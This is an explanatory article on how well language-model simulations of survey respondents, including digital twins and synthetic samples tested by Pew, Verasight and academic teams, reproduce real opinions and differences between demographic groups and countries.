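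The curves also differ from the raw gaps between groups. The curve for education compares people with the same income, party and so on. But a pollster who compares graduates with everyone else is also comparing richer people with poorer ones, so the difference in accuracy could be larger than the curve suggests. Each person also took part in only some of the 19 studies, and a person whose studies were hard for every twin would get a low score. The article mentions no correction for this, but anyone could use the public data to subtract each outcome's average accuracy before comparing people.

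Peng and colleagues call this pattern "representation bias" and find it plausible that the model's training data represent educated and moderate people better. That may be right, but other causes could produce the same curves.

### People with middling answers

Because the twins' answers vary so little, people whose own answers happen to lie near the twins' usual answer get a good score, whatever the model has learned about their group. Here is an invented model that answers 4 on a seven-point scale for everybody:

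| Group | Real answers | Individual accuracy | Real average | Simulated average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 3, 4, 5 | 0.89 | 4 | 4 |
| Divided | 1, 4, 7 | 0.67 | 4 | 4 |
| One-sided | 2, 2, 2 | 0.67 | 2 | 4 |

The model has the same accuracy for the divided group and the one-sided group. But it gets the divided group's average exactly right, and it misses the one-sided group's average by two points. With squared errors, the two sources of inaccuracy separate neatly:

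mean squared error = (mean signed error)² + variance of the signed errors.

Disagreement within a group adds to the variance, so a group can have a low accuracy score even when its simulated average is right.

This explanation fits the curves for political views and religious attendance well, since people with moderate views probably give fewer extreme answers. The overall results also support it. The model reached an accuracy of 0.734 without knowing anything about the person, so most of the score comes from its default answers. The full twins' answers were also closer to those defaults (an average distance of 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to the answers of the people they simulated (0.252). Accuracy therefore probably varies between people largely because some people's answers are further from the default than others'.

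However, the default isn't always in the middle. In one study, participants rated how much an advertising practice violated their privacy. For three of the six practices, every twin answered 1, "not at all", while people averaged between 1.7 and 2.7. On those practices, the model was perfectly accurate for people who also saw no violation. In a study of economic redistribution, the twins gave more extreme answers than people did. On whether the government should raise poor people's living standards, the standard deviation was 1.65 for twins and 1.28 for people, on a five-point scale. So moderate people don't have an advantage on every question.

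Knowledge questions may favour educated people in a similar way. In the study on fees, people picked the correct definition of a fee 51.75 percent of the time. Their twins did so 99.88 percent of the time, even though the prompt told the model to allow for human cognitive limitations. A twin that always answers correctly matches its person only when that person is also correct, so its accuracy equals the person's own score. If graduates know more about fees, their twins will look more accurate. Here too, the simulation would get the comparison between groups wrong, because it would show everyone scoring nearly 100 percent.

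Researchers could use the public data to test how much of the unevenness comes from default answers. They could score one fixed answer per outcome, such as the twins' average, against every participant and redraw the curves. If the curves looked much the same, the personal information in the prompts would have little to do with the unevenness. Peng and colleagues do not report this comparison.

### People who answer inconsistently

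Some people are hard to predict because their answers to the same question change over time. If someone answers 3 today and 5 in two weeks, no model can reliably match the answer. If such people are more common among those with less education, that group's twins will seem less accurate even when the model represents their views well. Like other random errors, these fluctuations don't necessarily shift the group's average.

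Researchers can use the retest in *Twin-2K-500* to calculate how consistently each person answered. In an invented example, the twins' accuracy is 0.76 for graduates and 0.72 for everyone else, while accuracy in matching their own earlier answers is 0.83 for graduates and 0.78 for the others. Dividing each group's twin accuracy by its consistency gives about 0.92 for both, so the graduates' apparent advantage disappears. If both groups had been equally consistent, the advantage would have remained. The team's model of accuracy included only demographic traits, so it can't distinguish between these two cases.

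This check would not be conclusive, because the repeated questions were mostly about classic experiments and product prices, and a person whose answers about prices change may still have very stable political views. Peng and colleagues could compare 200 people's answers on one scale in the new studies, which measures a taste for minimalism, with the answers the same people had given about four and a half months earlier. The correlation was high, at 0.75, but they don't break it down by group.

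The participants had also answered hours of questions before the new studies began. Careless people had many chances to drop out, so participants' consistency may differ less between groups here than in an ordinary survey.

Careless answers could also harm a twin by putting false information into its prompt. This probably has little effect on individual accuracy, because removing everything but the demographics barely changes that accuracy. It could have more effect on the correlation, which depends on the rest of the record.

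### Which way the errors point

Accuracy alone cannot confirm or rule out either explanation, and it doesn't show whether the twins' answers were too high or too low. For one topic, though, Peng and colleagues report how the twins' answers varied with political views. In the study on fees, 400 people rated their support for government regulation of pricing from 1 to 7. The researchers related these ratings to political views on a five-step scale from very liberal to very conservative.

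Each step towards the conservative end lowered support by 0.44 points among people and 0.97 points among twins. Over the four steps from one end to the other, the gap is about 1.8 points among people and about 3.9 among twins.

For a person with average political views in this sample, the twins overstated support by 0.44 points. This error rose by 0.53 points with each step in the liberal direction and fell by the same amount with each step in the conservative direction, so the twins understated support for more conservative people. An accuracy curve would not show this change from overstating to understating.

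The simulation more than doubled the gap, which Peng and colleagues describe as stereotyping. A pull towards a default answer would have made the gap smaller. Their broader evidence for stereotyping is that the full twins' answers were closer to those of demographics-only twins (an average distance of 0.132) than to the default answers or the real ones. This suggests that the model relies heavily on demographics, but not that it exaggerates their effect, because a model could rely on demographics alone and still get every group's average right.

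The regression on political views is better evidence of exaggeration, but it covers only one topic. In the study on minimalism, people who scored high on the minimalism scale preferred sparsely furnished rooms, and so did their twins. The relationship looked slightly stronger among the twins, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Anyone could use the public data to run the same regression for all 164 outcomes, using education, income and religious attendance as well as political views. That would show which group averages are wrong and in which direction. The published curves cannot show this, so they are weak evidence that comparisons between groups, such as richer and poorer Americans, are biased.

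### Differences between subjects

The differences between topics come from a preregistered analysis. The team gave each outcome one or more labels and estimated how the correlation between twins and people varied with these labels, accounting for similarities among outcomes from the same study. Correlations were higher for cognitive skills, technology, personality, conflict and helping others. They were lower for politics, for questions with a socially desirable answer and for questions whose wording differed between participants, as it does in many experiments.

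Only 12 outcomes had the political label, compared with 55 for social desirability, so the result for politics is less certain. The correlation also varied a lot between outcomes. It was about 0.62 for each of two questions on redistribution, but between −0.07 and 0.09 for the three privacy questions on which the twins' answers varied at all. The twins may have done well on personality partly because the data used to build them included people's earlier answers to the minimalism scale.

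The low correlations on socially desirable questions could have a harmless cause. If nearly everyone gives the respectable answer, there is little variation left to predict. But the averages were off too, often in the respectable direction:

| Outcome | People | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees to be an organ donor | 59% | 71% |
| Willing to pay higher taxes for health care (1 to 5) | 3.27 | 3.61 |
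| Trusts other people (1 to 3) | 1.73 | 2.22 |

Such a shift may be larger for some groups than for others. For example, if one group is franker about its distrust of other people, its twins will be less accurate, and the simulated gap between the groups will be too small.

In some experiments, the twins' reactions matched the published literature better than they matched those of the real people. Earlier research had found that thinking about accuracy first makes people favor true headlines over false ones more strongly when deciding what to share. Peng and colleagues repeated this with 1,003 people and a new set of entertaining headlines. Two versions of the treatment had no measurable effect on this preference among people, but increased it among the twins by 0.61 and 0.44 points on a six-point scale.

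The opposite happened in a study with newly written shopping choices. Adding a clearly inferior product made people, but not their twins, more likely to choose the similar but better one. Psychologists call this increase the attraction effect.

Such errors were hard to predict. The team asked 68 people, mostly academics, managers and students, to predict the results of five of the experiments, for people and for twins. The 95 percent confidence interval of their predictions contained the actual effect in all five experiments for people, but in only two for twins. This suggests that researchers can't rely on their own judgment to tell which simulated effects are wrong.

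## Pew's test of synthetic survey samples

Peng and colleagues' twins exaggerated a political gap on one topic, price regulation. A test by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, suggests that the problem is more general. Pew examined whether a synthetic sample, the pollsters' term for a set of simulated participants, could reproduce the results of a high-quality poll. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith et al., 2026) concludes that surveys of digital twins estimate public opinion poorly. The errors were especially large for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

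The team gave the twins profile information and looked at how the results varied by AI model. It also looked separately at topical questions, factual knowledge and how certain the twins sounded. Topical questions about events after a model's training cutoff are a useful check against leakage.

### Too divided and too unanimous

Smith (2026) reports in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* that simulated participants tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups, and that they make some answers look nearly universal. A single fault could produce both distortions, even though the first overstates disagreement and the second understates it.

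Suppose 60 percent of the people who fit a certain profile would say yes to a question. A faithful simulation would have 60 of 100 such twins say yes. A model that always gives the likeliest answer would have all 100 say yes. Real models may fall somewhere in between, and a simple formula for that is

simulated share = pᵏ ÷ (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ),

where p is the true share of yeses. With k = 1 the simulation is faithful, and the larger k is, the more the majority answer takes over. With k = 3, invented groups A and B come out like this:

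| True support (A / B) | Simulated support | True gap | Simulated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 40 | 77 / 23 | 20 | 54 |
| 70 / 55 | 93 / 65 | 15 | 28 |
| 90 / 80 | 99.9 / 98.5 | 10 | 1.4 |

In the first two rows, the simulation exaggerates the gap. In the last row, nearly all simulated respondents in both groups say yes, so a real difference of 10 points almost disappears. Halving every simulated gap to correct the exaggeration would make the last row even less accurate.

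This formula doesn't depend on what the model has learned about either group. Stereotyping is a different explanation. The model may have been trained on so much text about what Republicans supposedly think that it gives nearly every simulated Republican those views. Pew's two distortions fit both explanations, and both could contribute.

Researchers could try to tell the two causes apart by asking the model what percentage of a group would say yes. If the cause is overconfidence in the most likely answer, most of the exaggeration should disappear, because the model no longer has to choose one answer for each person. If the model has a stereotyped idea of the group, its percentages should also be too extreme. Chen and colleagues' results give some reason to expect an improvement, since three of the four models they tested came much closer to the human distributions when they gave percentages.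 But those distributions covered whole populations, and a model could be accurate about a country as a whole while exaggerating the differences between groups within it.

### What a given error does to a poll

Mercer and Lau, who co-wrote the Pew report, had earlier studied errors in ordinary online polls. *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (Mercer and Lau, 2023) defines the average absolute error as the average size of a survey's errors over many questions, ignoring their direction. Like individual accuracy, this measure is a poor guide to gaps between groups.

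Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people, has also run four studies of synthetic samples. Its *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports an error of 6.6 points for the public as a whole, but 13.8 for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. The error is larger for every group than for the public, so errors in opposite directions must have cancelled. A customer who checked only the national figures would think the error was about half what it was for either party.

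The next table uses invented figures for true support for a policy, 80 percent among Democrats and 30 percent among Republicans, with parties of equal size. The errors in every column are the same size as Verasight's, and only their direction changes.

| | True | Errors away from the middle | Errors towards the middle | Both too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 80 | 93.8 | 66.2 | 93.8 |
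| Republicans | 30 | 18.3 | 41.7 | 41.7 |
| **Gap** | 50 | 75.5 | 24.5 | 52.1 |
| **Both parties together** | 55 | 56.1 | 54.0 | 67.8 |

In the second column of figures, the error in the gap is 13.8 − (−11.7), or 25.5 points. This is the kind of distortion Pew describes. A senator looking for support from both parties might give up on the policy, believing that fewer than one Republican in five likes it when three in ten do. If the errors were towards the middle instead, the senator would think the issue only half as partisan as it is. In both cases, the estimate of support across the two parties combined is off by only about a point.

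The last column has the worst overall figure but by far the best gap. A table of average absolute errors by party would look the same for all three simulations.

### Why other tests find the opposite

Verasight's simulations pulled the groups towards an even split, which made the parties look too similar. Pew found the opposite, although both organisations simulated Americans.

The choice of questions may explain part of the conflict. A model that has learned that Democrats and Republicans usually differ by about 40 points might predict roughly that gap every time. It would then exaggerate the gap on a question where they differ by 10 points and shrink it on one where they differ by 80. A test made up mostly of questions about the president would therefore find that the model's gaps are too small, while a test with many everyday questions would find that they are too large. *When LLMs Speak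 for Groups* (Ratto, 2026), a study of surveys from the United States and Canada, found both kinds of distortion, depending on the topic. Prompts and models could also matter.

So it would be a mistake to assume that language models always exaggerate gaps and to correct for this in advance. Doing that to Verasight's simulations would shrink gaps that were already too small.

The two organisations agree more closely about the size of the problem within groups. Verasight found that synthetic samples can reproduce the broad pattern of partisan opinion on a few prominent political questions, but fail on almost everything else and in results broken down by group.

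### Republicans and Black adults

Pew found large errors for Black adults as well as for Republicans. Most Black adults vote for Democrats, so a leftward lean in the models is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the errors.

Caricature would explain both. A model that has learned that most Black Americans vote for Democrats may give nearly all of them a typical Democrat's opinions, and so miss those who are more conservative on some questions or who like a Republican president. An earlier Verasight test fits this explanation. GPT-4o-mini overstated Black respondents' disapproval of Donald Trump by 15 points, according to the online magazine Futurism. If their real disapproval had been 70 percent, the simulation would have shown 85 percent, halving the share who did not disapprove. A campaign might then decide that few of these voters were worth talking to.

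This is one error on one question by a small model, so it can't show what went wrong in Pew's test. It also doesn't show whether the simulated gap between Black and white Americans was wrong, because that also depends on the error for white respondents.

Chance also makes small groups look worse. Suppose twins get a yes-or-no question wrong for 30 percent of people, and the mistakes are equally likely in both directions. The mistakes cancel out in the long run, but the group's average will typically be off by about 2 points in a sample of 500 people, compared with 1 point in a sample of 2,000. This could matter for Black adults, who are a minority in any national sample. One of Pew's regular surveys had 5,119 participants in total (Gottfried, Bishop and Anderson 2026, *Methodology*). Chance can hardly explain the errors for Republicans, who are a large part of any such sample.

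Pew's result is about opinions, and tests of how people react to treatments, discussed below, have found the opposite partisan pattern.

### Attempts to improve the samples

A poor result could mean only that the researchers wrote poor prompts. Synthetic samples had mostly done badly in Verasight's first three studies, so to address this objection it tried to build the strongest system it could for the fourth. Newer models did not help, nor did giving them live news or using more AI agents.

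Live news did not improve the estimates, which suggests that outdated knowledge is not the models' main problem. News reports mostly describe what happened, and a model still has to infer how a 60-year-old Republican in Ohio feels about it. Adding more agents doesn't solve the problem either, because it reduces only random error.

Switching models did not help Peng and colleagues either. These results make it less likely that the errors come from one careless choice of model, though better methods could still reduce them.

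### How far the results reach

Both testers, Pew and Verasight, have a stake in the answer. Two days before its report came out, Pew published its rules for using AI in *How Pew Research Center is*, where Deane (2026) promises that real people answer Pew's surveys and that Pew does not use AI to model public opinion. Verasight sells access to human respondents and could lose any customer who is satisfied with a simulation. Companies that sell synthetic samples have the opposite interest. Pew's report includes its prompts and the full list of variables in the profiles, so a sceptic can at least see what the models were told and try something better.

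The quality of the human answers also matters, because people can now use AI to fill in surveys. If many respondents in a benchmark were really bots, a synthetic sample could match it well and still be wrong about the public. Pew's usual panel is fairly safe from this because its members are randomly selected and each has a single account. In an interview on polling, the Pew Research Center calculates that a person with five AI accounts could make $30,000 a month from surveys that anyone can join, but only about $22 from Pew's own panel.

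The results come from one country, where party predicts opinions on many subjects, so a model that relies too heavily on party has many chances to exaggerate partisan differences. In a country with a dozen parties and looser loyalties, the same model might exaggerate less, or might have learned too little about the parties to distinguish their voters. The results also depend on the models, prompts and profiles that the researchers chose. In the same interview, Pew's Courtney Kennedy accepts that AI may come to imitate people's answers more accurately. Pollsters would still need new answers from real people to check whether it had improved.

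## Disadvantaged groups in ten North American surveys

Governments and companies could use simulated participants for much more than political polls. A health department might want to know who struggles to get a doctor's appointment, or a job centre might ask how people without work see their chances of finding a job. Ratto tested three leading language models on questions from ten recent, high-quality surveys of the United States and Canada. The questions covered health, employment, crime, politics, technology use, education and values.

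Across all the questions, the models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. They would have been more accurate if they had ignored which groups people belonged to.

### Scoring a group instead of a person

Ratto used persona prompts to make the models answer as members of groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment, and compared the results with the same groups' answers in the surveys. This kind of test requires a model to match the spread of answers within a group, not to predict what any one person will say. If 30 percent of a group say yes, the model only has to get close to 30 percent.

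Da Silva and colleagues, whose team includes Ratto, scored groups in a similar way in their study of the World Values Survey. Their measure is the distance that answers would have to move for the simulated distribution to match the real one. For a question with K ordered options, it is

distance = (1 ÷ (K − 1)) × sum of |cumulative simulated share − cumulative real share|,

where the sum runs over every option except the last. If a question has four options and the simulation puts 10 people in 100 one option too high, the distance is 0.1 ÷ 3, or about 0.033. If it puts everyone at the wrong end of the scale, the distance is 1. Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance over all groups.

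The groups were very narrow. Each was one combination of country, survey wave, sex, age, education, employment and marital status, which made 687 groups for most questions.

### The survey average as a competitor

Ratto found that the models' answers for specific groups were less accurate than using the survey's average answer for every group. Doing worse than this baseline is a more serious failure than doing worse than the lookup table that Chen and colleagues used, because the survey average contains no information specific to any group.

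It follows that a persona prompt is a poor way to learn about a group when a survey has already asked the question. Someone who wants to know what low-income Canadians think would do better, on average, to assume that they think what Canadians in general think. (Looking up the low-income respondents in the survey would be better still.)

Da Silva and colleagues similarly found that the survey average was at least as accurate as the model in 157 of 164 combinations of model version, question and method. The average's accuracy ranged from 0.848 to 0.915 depending on the question, so its error ranged from 0.085 to 0.152. This error is how far the groups typically are from the average. Most of the models had a larger error, although a model that predicted each group accurately could have removed all of it.

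However, a model can lose to the average and still be useful. In this invented example, the figures are the percentages of four equally large income groups who had trouble getting medical care:

| | Real | Average for everyone | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest income | 40 | 25 | 52 | 16 |
| Lower middle | 30 | 25 | 42 | 30 |
| Upper middle | 20 | 25 | 32 | 35 |
| Highest income | 10 | 25 | 22 | 19 |
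| **Average size of error** | | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| **Lowest minus highest** | 30 | 0 | 30 | −3 |

Both models are less accurate than simply using the average, and by the same margin. But Model A's estimates are 12 points too high for everyone, so the gaps between groups are correct, and a health department could use them to decide where to open clinics. Model B gets the overall level right but the gaps wrong, so a department that relied on it would open clinics for the wrong people.

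Ratto's other results suggest that the real models were more like Model B. The three models rarely reproduced which groups differ most, whereas a model whose only error was a constant shift would always have done so.

A new question has no survey average, so a researcher could instead use the model's overall answer as the estimate for every group. Persona details are worth including only if they make those estimates more accurate.

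There is a simple condition for this. Let d be how far each group's real answer is from the real average, and s how far its simulated answer is from the simulated average. Any constant shift drops out. If the groups are equally large, ignoring them leaves a mean squared error of Var(d), while using the personas leaves

Var(s) + Var(d) − 2r × SD(s) × SD(d),

where r is the correlation between s and d. The personas therefore help only if

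SD(s) ÷ SD(d) < 2r.

If the correlation is 0.3 and the simulated groups differ as much as the real ones do, the ratio is 1. That is more than 0.6, twice the correlation, so the personas make the estimates worse. If the simulated differences are half as large as the real ones, the same personas help a little. So when a model's group differences match the real ones only weakly, the model gets a better accuracy score if those differences are very small. A researcher who picks the model with the best score may therefore pick the one that shows the smallest gaps between groups.

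### Whom the models get wrong

Like Ratto, Peng and colleagues found lower accuracy for people with less education and lower incomes. But they measured accuracy for individuals, so disagreement or inconsistent answers within a group could lower its score. These matter much less when accuracy is measured for the group as a whole, as Ratto did, so Ratto's result is better evidence that the models misrepresent the groups themselves.

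Averaging could still explain part of the pattern. If 80 percent of a population belongs to the majority and 20 percent to a minority, and the two groups' support for a policy differs by 20 points, the overall average is 4 points from the majority's level of support and 16 points from the minority's. A model that gave everyone the average answer would be four times as wrong about the minority, even if it had learned nothing false about that group.

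This explanation works less well for education. Most American adults have no bachelor's degree, so the national average is closer to their answers than to those of graduates. A model that gave the average answer regardless of education should therefore be more accurate for non-graduates. The education result probably means that either the models' default answers are closer to what educated people say, or the models are wrong about less educated people in some more specific way.

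Boelaert and colleagues (2025), whose data and prompts da Silva and colleagues reused, found that a group's distance from the model's average answer explained most of the error, a pattern they called machine bias. In their tests, the groups that were favoured varied by model and topic. This finding and Ratto's can both be right, though they seem to conflict. A model might place poor people too high on one question and too low on the next, while another model does the reverse. No group would then be consistently favoured, but the errors could still be larger for poor people over a whole set of questions.

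The disadvantage that Ratto found doesn't appear in every American survey with every model. *Fairness in LLM-Generated Surveys* (2025), which used public surveys from Chile and the United States, found lower accuracy for less educated people in Chile but a much weaker difference in the United States, where accuracy was also roughly even across social classes.

*AI-Augmented Surveys* (2023) found that a language model predicted individual people's answers in the General Social Survey less accurately if they had low socioeconomic status, belonged to a racial minority or supported no party. To test whether the language model caused these gaps, the researchers compared it with matrix factorization, a statistical method that predicts missing answers using only patterns in the survey data. Matrix factorization had similar gaps in accuracy, although it had never been trained on text from the internet.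 The researchers concluded that the opinions of some groups are probably less closely related to each other, so one answer is less useful for predicting another.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the comparison doesn't prove it. Black respondents make up only about 14 percent of the survey in a typical year, and matrix factorization learns from the same table, so both methods could be inaccurate for this group because they have too few of its answers. The explanation also concerns predictions about individuals and may not apply to group averages.

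Accuracy also varies more for some traits than for others. Da Silva and colleagues scored three things from 0 to 1: accuracy, whether the groups differ by the right amount, and whether the right groups differ. They then took the cube root of the three scores' product. Scores of 0.83, 0.60 and 0.06 give 0.31, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.50. They chose this method so that high average accuracy couldn't make up for confusing the groups.

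They then calculated the combined score separately for each age group, employment status and sex. The typical difference between the best and worst groups was 0.287 for age, 0.270 for employment status and only 0.054 for sex. These differences came mostly from the score for whether the right groups differ. A model that works about equally well for men and women may work much less well for students or pensioners, for example, and comparing its accuracy for men and women would not reveal this.

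Many researchers would have missed a problem with disadvantaged groups because they did not test for one. *Missing the Margins*, by Sen, Lutz and colleagues, reviewed 211 papers on how well language models represent demographic groups. Twenty-nine percent reached positive conclusions, but fewer than half of the papers that specified which groups they studied included marginalized ones.

### Gaps that shrink and gaps that grow

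According to Ratto, the models erased differences between groups on certain questions about access to services and other parts of everyday life. On other topics, they exaggerated differences by education, sex and race or ethnicity.

A simulation that misses a real difference between groups could do a lot of harm. If poor people have more trouble seeing a doctor than rich people do, but a simulation shows both having the same trouble, it would give a health department no reason to direct money towards the poor. Ratto warns against using current models to simulate people for policy design, or for advice on health and employment. Exaggerating a difference leads to other mistakes. If nearly all simulated people without degrees distrust technology, a job adviser might assume that a client without a degree does too.

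Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from 2023, understated the differences between groups on the World Values Survey's happiness question. Da Silva and colleagues measured how far apart the answers were for every possible pair of groups. The median distance was 0.115 among people but 0.033 in the model's answers, or 29 percent of the real size. The question has four options, and about 35 people in 100 would have to move by one option to turn one typical real group into another. For the simulated groups, 10 in 100 would have to move.

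Newer models had the same fault on some questions and the opposite fault on others. Da Silva and colleagues tested six open models and GPT-5.6 Terra on four questions, using up to two ways of getting answers:

| Question | Differences too small | Differences too large |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness and political ideology | 26 of 26 combinations | 0 of 26 |
| Religious attendance and social trust | 17 of 26 combinations | 9 of 26 |

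So these models compressed political differences, while Smith reports that Pew's simulation of Americans exaggerated differences between groups. The populations and questions differ too much to say which result is more typical. Whether a model seems to compress or exaggerate differences also depends partly on the method, which can be reading the model's probabilities or collecting written answers. Da Silva and colleagues therefore advise comparing models only when they were tested with the same method.

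Researchers can't predict from a question's subject whether models will flatten or exaggerate differences between groups. Ratto's results might suggest that models flatten differences in people's circumstances and exaggerate differences in their attitudes. But *Necessary for What?* (2026), which used American surveys on economic inequality and national identity, found nearly the reverse. Its models kept the differences in circumstances and flattened or even reversed those in attitudes. The World Values Survey results don't fit Ratto's pattern either, since some models exaggerated differences in attendance at religious services, which is a behavior, and all of them compressed differences in political ideology, which is an attitude.

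Exaggerated differences may come partly from stereotyped descriptions of groups in the training data. They may also come from the prompt, because naming a trait signals that it matters. Real surveys also record people's age and income, but they don't remind respondents of both before every question. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested the prompt's effect by changing one demographic detail of a simulated person at a time. The models' answers changed with every detail, and some of the resulting differences had no support in the human data.

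### The right amount of difference between the wrong groups

Ratto found that models rarely showed gaps between the right groups. When they don't, a researcher can't correct the results by doubling the gaps, even if a model always makes them half as large as they should be.

Da Silva and colleagues ranked all 235,641 pairs of the 687 groups from most alike to most different, once for the survey and once for the simulation. They then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which had a median of only about 0.06. This was the weakest of the three scores in 159 of the 164 combinations. Models that showed larger differences between groups were no better at reproducing which groups differed most. Only one of the nine combinations with exaggerated differences had a correlation above 0.1.

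In 30 combinations, the correlation was between −0.026 and zero, so these models had failed to learn which groups resemble each other. A strongly negative correlation would have been more informative, because researchers could have reversed the ranking.

The test is demanding because many of the 687 groups must be nearly identical in real life, and a model loses points for confusing the order of two tiny differences. Someone who only wants to compare rich and poor people doesn't need all 235,641 pairs in the right order. But Ratto, using broader groups and other surveys, also found that the models rarely got the biggest differences right, so the narrow groups are probably not the whole explanation.

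### Averaging models that disagree

The three models Ratto tested misrepresented groups in different ways, sometimes even for the same group on the same question. A company that switched model suppliers could therefore get a different picture of unemployed people.

An obvious remedy is to average the models. For a single estimate, this is safer than picking one at random, because

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance between the models.

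Suppose 40 percent of a group agree with a statement, and three models estimate 49, 34 and 43 percent. Their errors are +9, −6 and +3 points, so their average squared error is 42. The variance between the estimates is 38, so the squared error of their average is 42 − 38 = 4. The average estimate is 42 percent, which is 2 points too high. The more the estimates differ, the more averaging improves on picking one model at random. If the models had estimated 49, 46 and 52 percent, the average would have been 49 percent, still 9 points too high.

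Averaging the models' estimates is less useful for gaps between groups. If the real gap between two groups is 12 points and three models estimate it at 20, −10 and 2, the average is 4. When models disagree about which group is higher, their estimates offset each other and the average moves towards zero. Using the survey average as the prediction for every group also gives a gap of zero, and it doesn't require running three models. *Plausible but Not Valid* treats this loss of variety as a risk of combining models.

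Whether averaging helps therefore depends on which errors the models share, and researchers can learn that only from human answers. Comparing several models is still a cheap way to catch some bad estimates before paying for a survey. If one model puts low-income people 20 points above high-income people and another puts them 10 points below, at least one is wrong. Agreement between models is much weaker evidence that their estimates are right, since models trained on similar text can easily be wrong together.

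## Comparisons between countries and languages

Simulated participants would be most useful in countries where surveys are rare. But models' training data includes little text from many of these countries, so simulations may be least accurate there.

### Perceived support for climate action in 125 countries

Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, compared four models with the Gallup World Poll of 2021 and 2022. Interviewers had asked 129,902 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1 percent of their household income each month to fight global warming, and what percentage of people in their country they thought would do so. People in every country underestimated the share willing to give, by 28.7 percentage points on average. In Guinea, 83.6 percent were willing, but the average guess was 39.7 percent.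 In France, the figures were 51.1 and 38.1 percent.

The models predicted the average guess for each country as a single number, rather than simulating individuals. The shortest of the eight prompt versions contained only the country's name, and the longest added average age, education, religiosity, economic figures, temperature and the real percentage of people willing to pay.

| Model | Error, name only | Correlation, name only | Error, full description | Correlation, full description |
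|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.6 points | −0.11 | 5.1 points | 0.51 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.1 points | 0.10 | 6.8 points | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.0 points | −0.12 | 13.6 points | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0 points | 0.04 | 14.9 points | 0.70 |

Predicting the worldwide average for every country would have produced an error of 5.4 points, slightly more than Claude's 5.1. A regression that used only the real willingness figures had an error of 4.0 points.

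The models fail to rank countries correctly when the prompt contains only a country's name, with all four correlations close to zero. Adding demographic, economic and climate information did not raise the correlations, but adding the survey figure for willingness did. A model is hardly needed once that figure is available, because ranking countries by real willingness alone gives a rank correlation of 0.73 with the average guesses, while the models reached between 0.47 and 0.71.

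Some models also got the size of the differences wrong. In the human data, the average guess rises by about half a point for each extra point of willingness, if the other traits stay the same. Powdthavee and Geiger's regression results imply a rise of about a quarter of a point for Claude, half a point for Llama, three quarters for GPT-4o mini and almost a full point for Gemini. Claude therefore makes countries look too similar, while GPT-4o mini and Gemini exaggerate their differences.

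An earlier version of the study, *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026), gave a much higher correlation for Claude, 0.77. That figure is for the perception gap, which is real willingness minus the average guess. To get the simulated gap, the researchers subtracted Claude's estimate from the real willingness, so both gaps contained the same survey figure and were bound to resemble each other. Across countries, willingness has a standard deviation of 12.51 points, the average guess 7.40 and the gap 8.65, which together imply a covariance of 68.2 between willingness and guesses. A model that gave the same estimate for every country would therefore have scored

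(12.51² − 68.2) ÷ (12.51 × 8.65) = 0.82,

which is higher than Claude's score.

The earlier version also reports larger errors in poorer and less connected countries. GDP per capita accounted for between 11 and 27 percent of the variation in error, depending on the model, and internet use for between 8 and 24 percent. Powdthavee and Geiger attributed this to training data that underrepresent these countries. Another possible reason for GPT-4o mini and Gemini is that they raise their estimates too much where willingness to pay is high, and it is very high in some poor countries, such as Guinea and Afghanistan. The two models would overestimate most in such countries even if their training data covered all countries equally well. The average guess was nearly the same in Guinea and France, but Gemini's slope alone would make its estimate for Guinea about 30 points higher than for France. In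 the published version, the researchers accept that their design can't separate a lack of data from other kinds of misrepresentation.

Claude Haiku 4.5 could not supply the missing survey figure itself. Its estimates of each country's willingness, based on the other information, were off by 34.7 points on average and unrelated to the real figures. Using these estimates in the prompt in place of the real figures raised the error in the predicted guesses from 8.5 to 17.4 points and lowered the correlation from 0.72 to −0.08. So the method doesn't work in countries without a survey.

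### Testing whether the models remembered the survey

The survey results appeared in a paper in February 2024 and on a website in April 2024, so models with later training cutoffs could have memorized them. Powdthavee and Geiger looked for signs of memorization by comparing models with different cutoffs, giving each the full description in the prompt.

| Model | Training cutoff | Error | Correlation |
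|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | August 2023 | 7.3 points | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | October 2023 | 13.6 points | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | 5.2 points | 0.66 |
| *Publication of the survey results* | *February–April 2024* | | |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | July 2024 | 5.1 points | 0.51 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | August 2024 | 6.8 points | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | 14.9 points | 0.70 |
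| Claude Haiku 4.5 | July 2025 | 8.3 points | 0.61 |

The first test covered the four models from the main study. Gemini had the latest training cutoff and the largest error. If memory helped, models with later cutoffs should have had smaller errors.

Four models are too few to show much, as the researchers acknowledge. Four models can be ordered by error in 24 ways, so even a perfect downward trend would appear by chance one time in 24. Only GPT-4o mini has a cutoff before publication, so anything peculiar to that model would look like an effect of its cutoff. Gemini's tendency to follow the willingness figure too closely could also hide any benefit from memory.

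The researchers then compared older and newer versions from the same developer, which removes some of these differences. The older Llama model had a smaller error than the newer one. Claude 3 Haiku did slightly better than Claude Haiku 4.5, but Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose cutoff also falls after publication, had the smallest error of the three. Powdthavee and Geiger conclude that neither family shows the advantage that memory would produce. The correlations support this conclusion, since the older version had the highest correlation in both families, but Claude's errors are ambiguous because the result depends on which newer version is used.

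A new model version also differs from an old one in much more than its training cutoff. If other changes increased the error by 2 points and memory of the survey results reduced it by 2, the comparison would show no change in error. To address this, researchers could add a similar survey published long before all the cutoffs. If newer versions improved on the climate survey but not on the older one, memory would be the likely reason.

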